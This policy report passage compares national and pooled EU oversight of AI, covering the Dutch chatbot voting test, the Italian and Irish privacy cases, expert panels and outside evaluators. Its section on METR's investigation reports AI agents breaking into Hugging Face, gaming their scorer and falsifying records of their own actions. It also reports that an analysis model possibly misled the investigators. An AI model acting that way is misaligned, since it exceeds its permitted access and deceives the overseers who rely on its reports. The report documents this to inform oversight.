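| Dutch test of voting advice | Output testing | Results published eight days before the election | Warning to voters and a request to companies |
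| Italy and ChatGPT | Document review | 10 days from the data leak to an urgent order, 19 more months to a fine | Changes to ChatGPT; a court annulled the fine |
| Ireland and Meta AI | Talks about training plans | A pause of nearly a year | Training resumed with more safeguards |
| Ireland and Grok | Court application over training data | August to September 2024 | X stopped using the posts |

The Dutch test is the clearest example of how proximity helps a national regulator. More and more voters were asking chatbots which party to choose in the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, so the AP tested the advice they were getting. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). It then compared the answers with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established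 Dutch tools that ask voters 30 questions and show which parties fit their answers.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share of the recommendations at about 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's at about 25%. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

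Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, and the AP used the same number of profiles for each. If the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party, the two parties they favoured would have come first in about 13% of cases. The gap between that and the observed 56% is far too large to be due to chance, and a few hundred questions would have been enough to reveal it.

The test could not show what caused the gap. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a language model picks the party that seems a safe choice for one end of the political spectrum and has trouble telling similar parties apart. But he told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that neither the authority nor the public could work out exactly why a chatbot gave a particular answer. Testing his explanation would require experiments on the models themselves.

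The AP warned voters not to rely on chatbots and called on the companies to stop their products from giving voting advice, but it issued no formal order. *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the AP also shared its findings with the European Commission, and suggests that they might expose the three companies to action under the AI Act's rules for models. A Dutch minister later said, in a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the report had helped prompt talks with companies that offer language models.

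A specialist in Brussels could have run the same test, but only if they knew that the Dutch tools existed and cared which small parties were missing. Independence also mattered, because a minister whose own party was standing in the election could hardly have published a study of which parties the chatbots favoured without arousing suspicion.

Under the amended AI Act, however, the AP could do little more than publish its findings, because the AI Office supervises all four chatbots. If the AP asked the Office to act, the election could be over before the Office replied.

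### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have revealed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of the leak from the press and opened an investigation. Ten days after the bug, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

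By then the Garante's concerns went well beyond the leak. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data and appeared to have no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT also sometimes produced false information about people, and OpenAI did not check whether users were old enough to use it.

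On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. The company had to publish a notice about training and let people object to the use of their data. It also had to let them have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. Finally, it had to ask users their age and plan a stronger age check.

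OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. Some of the changes were simple, such as requiring new users to enter a date of birth, which a child can easily make up. The company said it was still researching how to correct false information, though people could send in requests. At the end of September, OpenAI chose a provider for the stronger age check. One of the provider's methods estimated a person's age from a selfie, with an error of 1.79 years.

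Even so, the order had a large effect for one national authority acting alone. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with concrete changes, within weeks, to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The Garante achieved this without testing the model. It gathered the evidence for its investigation through two written requests for information, in April and October 2023, and OpenAI replied with a description of how it had trained its models. The company said, for instance, that it left out websites with large amounts of personal data and used software to remove personal details. To find out how well these filters worked, someone would have had to inspect the training data or try to extract personal details from the model.

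The formal case took much longer. The Garante notified OpenAI of the alleged violations in January 2024, heard its defence that spring and decided in November to fine the company €15 million. The Garante also ordered a six-month public information campaign.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act on its own territory. In February 2024, after the Garante had opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment and so became the lead authority. The Garante sent it the part of the case about continuing violations and kept the part about violations it considered finished. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the whole case,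 because competence is determined at the time of the final decision.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a paper by legal scholars, criticises the ruling. It questions whether Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If Ireland cannot, no authority may be able to act on violations from ChatGPT's launch. The paper also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment that about a dozen authorities are investigating. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could halt all those cases by opening an EU office and having it recognised. When the ruling came out, the Garante said it needed to see the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal.

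The Italian fine therefore failed for reasons unrelated to technical skill. More staff might have helped the Garante finish before February 2024, in which case the change of lead authority would have come too late to affect its decision.

The ChatGPT investigations also show the limits of having many authorities. Spain, Poland, France and several German states all investigated the chatbot, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. By March 2026 none had published a final decision on the launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, although the transfer to Ireland may have absorbed some of those cases. Having several authorities meant that one acted quickly, but the others added little that outsiders can see.

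### Ireland, Meta AI and Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for Meta and X, which run their European businesses from Dublin. In 2024 both companies wanted to train language models on what Europeans had posted on their platforms.

Meta planned to use public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. After what the Cross-Border Data Forum calls "intensive engagement" with the DPC, the company agreed in June 2024 to pause. Before Meta resumed in May 2025, it improved its notices and the process for objecting, removed identifying details from the data and added filters to the model's output.

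The DPC treated X more harshly. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the company from using public posts by EU users to train Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI. No lead authority had used such powers over AI before. X agreed to permanently stop using the data, and the court case ended in September, but the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the training of Grok in April 2025.

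In these two cases the DPC delayed one company's plans for the whole EU and took another to court, although critics often accuse Ireland of being too gentle with the American companies it hosts. The DPC's actions count against the idea that a small country will always give way to a large investor. But it settled with both companies and fined neither, and Meta eventually trained on the posts.

In both cases, the dispute was about which data the company would use, so the DPC could question the company about its plans without needing to know what the finished models could do. It also helped that Meta had not yet started training, so the DPC could still shape it. Once a company has trained a model, it cannot easily remove one person's data from it.

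### Opinion 28/2024

The talks with Meta also led the DPC to ask the EDPB for a common European position. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The opinion guides national authorities on how to apply the GDPR to AI models, but it does not bind companies directly.

The Opinion first considers whether a trained model still contains personal data. The Board said that authorities must decide this case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through ordinary questions. The Board was replying to developers who had argued that a model is anonymous because it is only a large set of numbers.

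Under the Opinion, a company can use "legitimate interest" instead of consent as its legal basis for training a model if it has a lawful purpose, needs the personal data to achieve it, and does not override the rights of the people concerned. If a company trained a model unlawfully, its later use of the model may be unlawful too, unless it has made the model anonymous.

The anonymity test is the most technically demanding part. The Board expects authorities to examine a developer's documentation, including evidence of how well the model resists attempts to extract training data. In one such attack, a tester gives the model the beginning of a text that may have been in its training data and checks whether the model completes it word for word. An authority can read a company's report on these attacks without special equipment, but to verify the report it has to run the attacks itself or find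 someone who can.

The Cross-Border Data Forum sees a growing gap between the guidance that privacy authorities publish on AI and the formal decisions they make. The Opinion helps here by giving 27 authorities the same questions to ask, but it does not provide the staff to check the answers.

### What output tests miss

There is no public sign that the Dutch, Italian or Irish authority examined a model's internal workings in these cases, or tested whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. The Dutch authority ran the only experiment, using the chatbots as any customer could.

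A test of a few hundred conversations can miss rare behaviour. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a tester who holds 200 has about a 2% chance of seeing it. The tester would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. If the same chatbot had a million conversations a day, it would give around 100 dangerous answers in that time.

A capability can also stay hidden no matter how many ordinary questions a tester asks. It may appear only when an expert breaks a task into steps, connects the model to other software or gets around its safeguards. Finding such a capability requires a model evaluation, with access and skills that none of these authorities used.

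Supporters of national supervision can reply that the AI Act makes the AI Office, not national AI authorities, responsible for finding such capabilities. A national authority has to know how a product treats its users, and a bias that affects more than half of all answers is easy to find. The reply is convincing for weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger hardly depends on the country.

The argument is less convincing for the products that remain under national supervision, because these can also fail in rare cases. A small firm might sell an image generator built on a rented model. Its safeguards have to prevent the generator from producing child sexual abuse material, and an authority that tries only obvious requests will learn little about them. A hospital might buy an outside firm's assistant that recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 cases.

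A regulator may not need a frontier laboratory to find faults in an AI system. A short program can send 30,000 questions to a medical assistant overnight. Judging the answers is harder, and takes a doctor who knows local practice or an automatic grader whose accuracy someone has checked. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has asked the government to invest in regulators' capacity. Its February 2026 report also calls for test facilities to study how AI can spread failures from one system to another.

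## The case for pooling experts and tests across countries

Pooling would let small authorities share specialists, test environments and results while each kept its own legal powers. A Maltese inspector would still decide what to do about a hiring tool sold in Malta, but could use a test that a Dutch colleague designed and consult an expert whom Malta could not afford to employ full-time.

Pooling has official support. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. Its recitals give "the reinforcement of national capacities" as the reason for letting national authorities use the panel too. In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway made a similar argument at the global level.

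The case for pooling is the fixed-cost argument applied only to testing. Suppose 27 authorities want to know how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. Writing the questions and the software to send them costs F, and paying a local doctor to check the answers costs d in each country. If the authorities work separately, they spend 27(F + d). If they share the test, they spend F + 27d, and a local doctor still checks the answers in each country.

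### Borrowing experts from the Scientific Panel

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission took applications in the summer of 2025 and appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. The panel has 60 members, the most the rules allow, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country has between one and three members, as long as someone suitable applies. Malta has one and Germany has three, but members do not represent their governments.

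Suppose the Latvian authority suspects that a small firm's image generator lacks adequate safeguards against producing child sexual abuse material, and nobody on its staff knows how to test them. It can ask for the panel's help under Article 69 of the AI Act. In its request to the AI Office, the authority must explain what help it wants and why that help is necessary and proportionate. The Office must weigh the request against the panel's capacity and the needs of other countries. It has two weeks to decide, but they start only when the request is complete, so the decision can take longer if the Office has questions.

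If the Office agrees, the Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints two contributors and a rapporteur, who leads the work. The Latvian authority does not choose them. If the Office refuses, it has to give reasons.

Latvia may have to pay for the experts' help. The original Act left the fees to a later regulation, which did not set any. The Omnibus has since tied them to the rate the Commission pays the experts for its own requests, according to the amended Article 69 on ai-act-law.eu. The article still provides only that countries "may be required" to pay, which makes it hard for a small authority to budget.

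The experts may also need information from the company that made the underlying model, but they cannot demand it themselves. The rapporteur first needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then decides whether the Commission should send the company a request. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the reply, and only for a limited time. The Latvian authority could therefore receive a sound opinion without all the evidence behind it, and might struggle to defend in court a decision based on it.

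The panel's capacity is also limited. Its 60 experts could handle 20 national cases at once, with three on each, if they did no other work for the panel. But they also advise the AI Office, and most of them work at universities.

The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no request from a national authority. This is not strong evidence against the panel, because it was then five months old and most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. A special meeting on 9 October dealt with loss of control over models, the difficulty of monitoring them and the prospect of AI improving itself, all of which are questions for the AI Office.

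The panel's one tool of its own for such questions is a "qualified alert", which warns the Office that a model may pose a systemic risk. Sending one requires the agreement of a simple majority of the panel's members. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, open an evaluation or take no action. A national authority cannot issue an alert, but its evidence could prompt one.

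### Shared laboratories and sandboxes

Expert advice is of limited use to an authority without equipment, so Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", in effect shared laboratories. National authorities could ask them to test a product or give technical advice, and the laboratories would also develop new test methods. The EU can finance this kind of work under its general regulation on market surveillance.

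Such a laboratory may not exist yet. When the European Commission described the scientific support for enforcement in August 2026, it named the panel and the AI Office's lead scientific adviser but no testing structure. Without one, an expert who designs a test for the Latvian authority may have nowhere to run it.

The amended Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also lets countries run regulatory sandboxes jointly. Every member state needs at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, and the Commission may supply tools and technical support. A joint sandbox would give a small authority's staff practice with unfamiliar systems. It would not help them much with the image generator, because companies join a sandbox voluntarily and before they sell the product.

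### What privacy authorities have pooled

Data protection authorities have more experience of pooling. The European Data Protection Board runs a Support Pool of Experts, set up under its 2021–2023 strategy. An authority proposes a project that would also be useful to others, and the Board hires an outside specialist and publishes the result. The Board pays, so a small authority can get the work done without funding it.

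Several of the projects concern AI. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, a professional algorithm auditor, wrote a checklist for AI audits at the request of the Spanish authority, and the Board published it in 2024. The auditor starts with the model's documentation, then maps the whole system, identifies where bias could enter, and runs statistical tests for it. Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer, wrote a guide to the privacy risks of large language models, which the Board published in 2025. Croatia, a country of fewer than four million people, requested the guide, and authorities throughout the EU can use it.

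These projects show that pooling can work without a large institution. But they produced methods and training material, so an authority that wants to know whether a particular chatbot leaks personal data still has to run the test. To follow Galdon-Clavell's checklist, an inspector needs access to the system and enough knowledge of statistics to interpret the results.

### Joint tests by the International Network

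Governments outside the EU have gone further and tested models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU, and France is the only EU member state with its own seat.

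The network has held three joint tests. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that Singapore, Japan and the UK led it. According to the network's report on the exercise, participants tested two openly available models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the automatic graders varied in the same way, so people who spoke each language had to check the grading.

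This is the best evidence that a small member can contribute something a large one lacks. Kenya can judge whether an answer in Kiswahili is dangerous without having a frontier laboratory. Malta's authority could do the same for Maltese if someone else supplied the questions and the software.

The third test, which the network published in July 2025, aimed to improve methods for testing agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). None of the three tests checked whether a company had obeyed the law.

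In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice. It covers choosing a benchmark, making results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model (capability elicitation). Members also published papers on open questions, two of which are particularly suited to small regulators. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to work out first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. They should then start with light tests and go deeper only if those reveal something. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a complete AI system as people use it, which is the job the AI Act gives to national authorities.

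Participation is voluntary, and the network has no power to demand a model from a company. The Australian account of the second test and AISI's account of the third do not list the United States among the participants, although most of the leading developers are American. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the center "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

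### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Finland and Norway, each with five to six million people, want something more permanent. On 21 September 2026 their leaders published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also ask governments to coordinate standards, tell each other about serious incidents and give every part of the world access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation".

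The appeal also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution. The institution would set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when models cross agreed levels of capability. A small country could then rely on the institution's checks without negotiating with each developer. But the appeal leaves open who would pay, who would do the testing and whether a company could refuse.

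By the next day, 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The original signatories included the leaders of Latvia, Estonia, Iceland, Germany and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China. Without those two countries, an institution would have authority over hardly any of the companies that train frontier models, though it could still pool its members' testers.

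The idea still has some support. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* cites Finland's minister Lulu Ranne as saying that a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados heeded the call on 23 November. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and an open letter from three policy organisations, which Uuk summarised in November, urges the EU to support it.

A regional version may come sooner. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The group, which includes Latvia, is small enough to agree on a shared team of testers if its governments want one.

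### How one national agency assesses a medicine for everyone

The EU has pooled the assessment of medicines since 1995. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) organises the work, but staff at the national agencies do most of the scientific assessment. Regulation 726/2004 makes this centralised procedure compulsory for several kinds of medicine, including new cancer drugs. An application goes through five steps:

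1. The EMA's committee for human medicines appoints one of its members as rapporteur and, for a new drug, another as co-rapporteur. Each assembles a team at their national agency and can add assessors from other countries.
2. The company pays a fee and submits its data on manufacturing, laboratory studies and clinical trials.
3. The rapporteur's team circulates a first assessment by day 80. The other members comment, and by day 120 the committee sends the company its questions. The clock stops while the company answers.
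4. The committee adopts an opinion by day 210, with a vote if the members disagree.
5. The European Commission takes a decision that binds the whole EU, normally within 67 days.

The first Covid-19 vaccine that the EU authorised, from BioNTech and Pfizer, had a rapporteur from Sweden's agency and a co-rapporteur from France's. The other countries did not repeat the assessment, but their committee members could question it.

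Each member state has one vote on the committee, so Malta's counts as much as Germany's. In 2024 the EMA recommended 114 medicines, 46 of them with a new active substance. Those 46 needed about 92 rapporteurs and co-rapporteurs, or three to four per member state if the countries had shared the work equally, but agencies with more assessors lead more often. A small agency can join a multinational team and develop a speciality by assessing one part of an application, such as the laboratory studies.

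Company fees supply about nine-tenths of the EMA's budget. An application for a new active substance costs several hundred thousand euros, and the EMA passes part of that fee to the agencies that assess it. An agency that takes on more work can therefore hire more assessors.

Four conditions do much to explain why the procedure works, and frontier AI meets them only in part.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI in the EU |
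|---|---|---|
| Fees | Companies pay for each assessment | Missing: companies pay no fee when the AI Office evaluates a model |
| Duty to submit data | Companies submit full trial data before they can sell | Partly met: providers must keep documentation and supply it on request |
| Accepted test methods | Clinical trials and detailed scientific guidelines | Partly met: the International Network completed its first guidance in July 2026 |
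| Time limits | 210 days, not counting the company's time to answer | Partly met: deadlines for answering requests, none in the Act for finishing an evaluation |

Fees would be the easiest of these to copy, since that would only take a change in the law. The duty to submit data would be harder to copy, because it is enforced by a ban on selling the drug before approval. A drug company that withholds a trial result delays its own income, whereas a model provider can already be selling its model while the AI Office waits for an answer.

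Frontier models also appear too quickly, and there are too few of them, for the rapporteur system to be copied unchanged. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after announcing the first Mythos model, before a rapporteur's first report would have been due. If ten frontier models a year each needed a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, there would be 20 jobs for 27 countries, too few for most agencies to become good at the work. The system would better suit the hiring tools, medical assistants and other products that national authorities supervise, because there are many more of them and one authority could assess a product sold in ten countries.

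### Who acts on a shared result

In the centralised procedure for medicines, countries share the assessment but the Commission takes the decision, so the procedure is weaker support for leaving decisions with national authorities than it first appears. The AI Act's pooled bodies mostly give advice. The panel gives opinions, and the European AI Board has only advisory and coordinating tasks, as Marcelin notes. Two authorities could receive the same opinion on the same hiring tool and reach opposite decisions, or both could fail to act.

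Medicines law also has a procedure that leaves the decision with national agencies. A company can ask one country to assess a drug and several others to accept the result. Each country then issues its own authorisation and can refuse only if it sees a potential serious risk to public health. If the countries cannot settle a dispute over a refusal, the EMA's committee examines it and the Commission decides.

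The AI Act has a similar rule for dangerous systems. If a company does not fix a system that presents a risk, the national authority restricts it and notifies the other authorities. If neither they nor the Commission object within three months, the law treats the restriction as justified and the other authorities must take appropriate measures too. Otherwise, the Commission decides. A Latvian regulator's finding can therefore lead to a product's removal from the market in 27 countries, which addresses much of the worry that pooled experts would give advice with nobody to act on it. But one authority still has to open the case, and a pool of experts cannot force it to. The GDPR's procedure for cross-border cases also relies on one authority to take the lead, and some of those cases waited for years.

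### Secrets, free riders and part-time experts

Each additional country in a pool is another place where secrets can leak. Companies worry about their code and training methods. Evaluators need to protect their test questions, because if these become public, a developer can train a model on them and the test then measures little. They also need to protect instructions for getting round safeguards, which are dangerous in themselves. In its paper for the network, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks and the details of successful attacks on safeguards.

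The Scientific Panel deals with the problem by restricting access. Its members sign declarations of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. These restrictions protect companies reasonably well, but they might also keep the evidence from the Latvian authority. National medicines agencies handle drug companies' trade secrets every day, so an authority should not be excluded just because it is national. But a small AI authority would need secure computers and staff with the right clearance before it could ask for the same trust.

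Members of a pool also have an incentive to take more than they give. Suppose a shared test costs €1 million and is worth €100,000 to each of 27 countries. Together they gain €1.7 million, but no country would pay for the test alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. In medicines regulation, fees solve this problem because the agency that does the work receives the money. Under Article 69, a country that borrows experts may have to pay, but the money goes to the experts, most of them academics, and does not help any national authority build a team. Allowing some members to contribute little may still be sensible. Once a test is finished, another country can use it at very little cost, and a country with no AI testers now may later be the only one able to check a translation.

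The panel's members have other jobs, and some have worked for the companies whose models they may have to judge. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, both used to work at OpenAI. Members may not work for a provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, but people with earlier ties can serve. Members must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. A stricter rule would exclude many of the people who have tested frontier models, since much of that testing has happened inside the companies.

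The panel also overlaps with the regulator, since Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, is on the Commission's list of panel members. This may help the two bodies work together, but it would be awkward if the panel had to warn the Office about a risk the Office had overlooked.

The shortage of time is harder to fix with rules. A medicines assessor is usually a full-time employee who can work on an application for months, but a professor on the panel has to fit a case from Riga around teaching and research.

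## The case for outside evaluators

Organisations outside government, such as the Californian research non-profits METR and FAR.AI, already employ full-time staff who test frontier models or study how to test them. Supporters of outside evaluation want regulators to hire or accredit such organisations instead of trying to match their expertise. The specialists would run the experiments, while the regulator would set the standard, decide who may test against it, check the testers' work and make any enforcement decisions.

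Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this in 2019, in which governments would license private regulators and hold them to publicly set goals. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. The bill, which originally offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits, did not pass that year. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, now a member of the EU's Scientific Panel, launched an institute to promote independent audits of frontier AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with many co-authors, sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

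The best practical argument for outside evaluators is that the AI Office can hire them under contract without being bound by the EU's pay scales and citizenship rule, which apply when it recruits staff. An evaluator that works for several governments can also spread the cost of its tests among them, and its staff see models from more than one company.

Outside organisations can also move faster than a public employer, though slow public procurement can offset much of this advantage. The AI Office took about nine months to select a winner through an open tender for its largest known contract for this kind of work.

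### Who hires the evaluator, and who pays

Outside evaluation takes several forms in current law and practice, and they give the evaluator very different degrees of independence.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts under Article 92(2) | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| Contractors under the AI Office's tender | Commission | Commission | AI Office |
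| Notified bodies under Article 75(1e) | Commission | The company assessed | Commission |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company assessed | The company assessed | The company's board |

Under Article 92(2), the Commission can appoint experts from the Scientific Panel or elsewhere to evaluate a model. The European Commission's text of the article requires them to meet the same criteria as panel members, including independence from AI providers. They would have the strongest position of any outside evaluator because they would work with the Commission's legal right of access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the broad access powers in the draft procedure and recommended seven improvements to it. The Commission has not publicly opened an evaluation, so the arrangement is untried.

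The AI Office's contractors prepare tests before a case arises. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical help with systemic risks, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. Five of the tender's six lots covered kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and socio-technical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use a model. The sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents.

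A consortium led by FAR.AI won the first lot. It will supply threat models (accounts of how an attacker could use AI), benchmarks, and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One member, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, had already won a contract for similar tests from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). The Commission has therefore bought American expertise that it could not have hired as staff.

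Another member, SaferAI, also publicly advises the Office on how to enforce the Act. This is not improper, but an organisation that sells evaluations stands to gain if the regulator orders more of them.

Notified bodies are private or public organisations that a state has approved to assess products against EU law. Under Article 75(1e), which the Omnibus added, the Commission must use notified bodies to assess, on its behalf, high-risk systems that the AI Office oversees and that need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The Commission can immediately withdraw the task from a body that does it badly. But the provider pays the notified body directly, according to the official text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

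Notified bodies will assess few systems under the EU AI Act. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. The main exception is for biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose provider has not fully applied an EU technical standard. The Act does not require assessment by a notified body for general-purpose models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, leaves most oversight to the companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the Accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to receive the reports. Basu (2026),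 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards, so the auditors may start work before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

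The EU also relies on evaluators that developers choose. Under its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most capable models should generally bring in independent evaluators, unless they have searched and found nobody qualified. The European Commission has asked experts to help it decide what qualifications and independence these evaluators should have. Until it decides, providers have considerable freedom to choose who qualifies.

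### METR's six days at OpenAI

The July break-in at Hugging Face led to an unusually detailed outside investigation. OpenAI had set its agents hacking exercises, called ExploitGym, in test environments that were supposed to be separate. On 29 July, 16 days after the last significant attack, OpenAI agreed terms with METR. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR published the results on 26 August.

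According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including their unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board the agents had set up, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data.

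The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had received exercises they could not solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. Agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all small.

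The investigation was fast for a team of three. In November the AI Office was still sending OpenAI written questions about safety incidents, though its questions partly differed from the team's. The investigators also got better evidence by going back. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a set that covered most of the agents involved.

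OpenAI nevertheless controlled the terms. It set the dates under investigation and agreed seven questions with METR, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded four questions that a regulator would want answered: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether the planned remedies were adequate.

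OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. It also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stood by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

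METR took no payment, but it used an estimated $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models because nobody could read so many transcripts in six days. That is about a quarter of the value of the average lot in the AI Office's tender, for one incident. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

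An air-accident investigator can collect evidence without the airline's consent and publish findings the airline dislikes. METR had no such powers. According to The Decoder, it had called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. Experts working under Article 92 would have a legal right to model access in Europe, but only if the Act turns out to cover testing before release.

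### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

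The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information even when it has invited an evaluator in, and it is not publicly established that the dispute concerned the Hugging Face investigation. But whatever the reason for these dismissals, if employees believe that talking to an evaluator might get them fired, they will say less, and the evaluator will learn less even if the company fully complies with their agreement.

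Legal powers would help because a regulator that appointed the evaluator could specify in writing which employees the evaluator may question and what those employees may disclose. Under the White House Accord, the company sets these rules for auditors.

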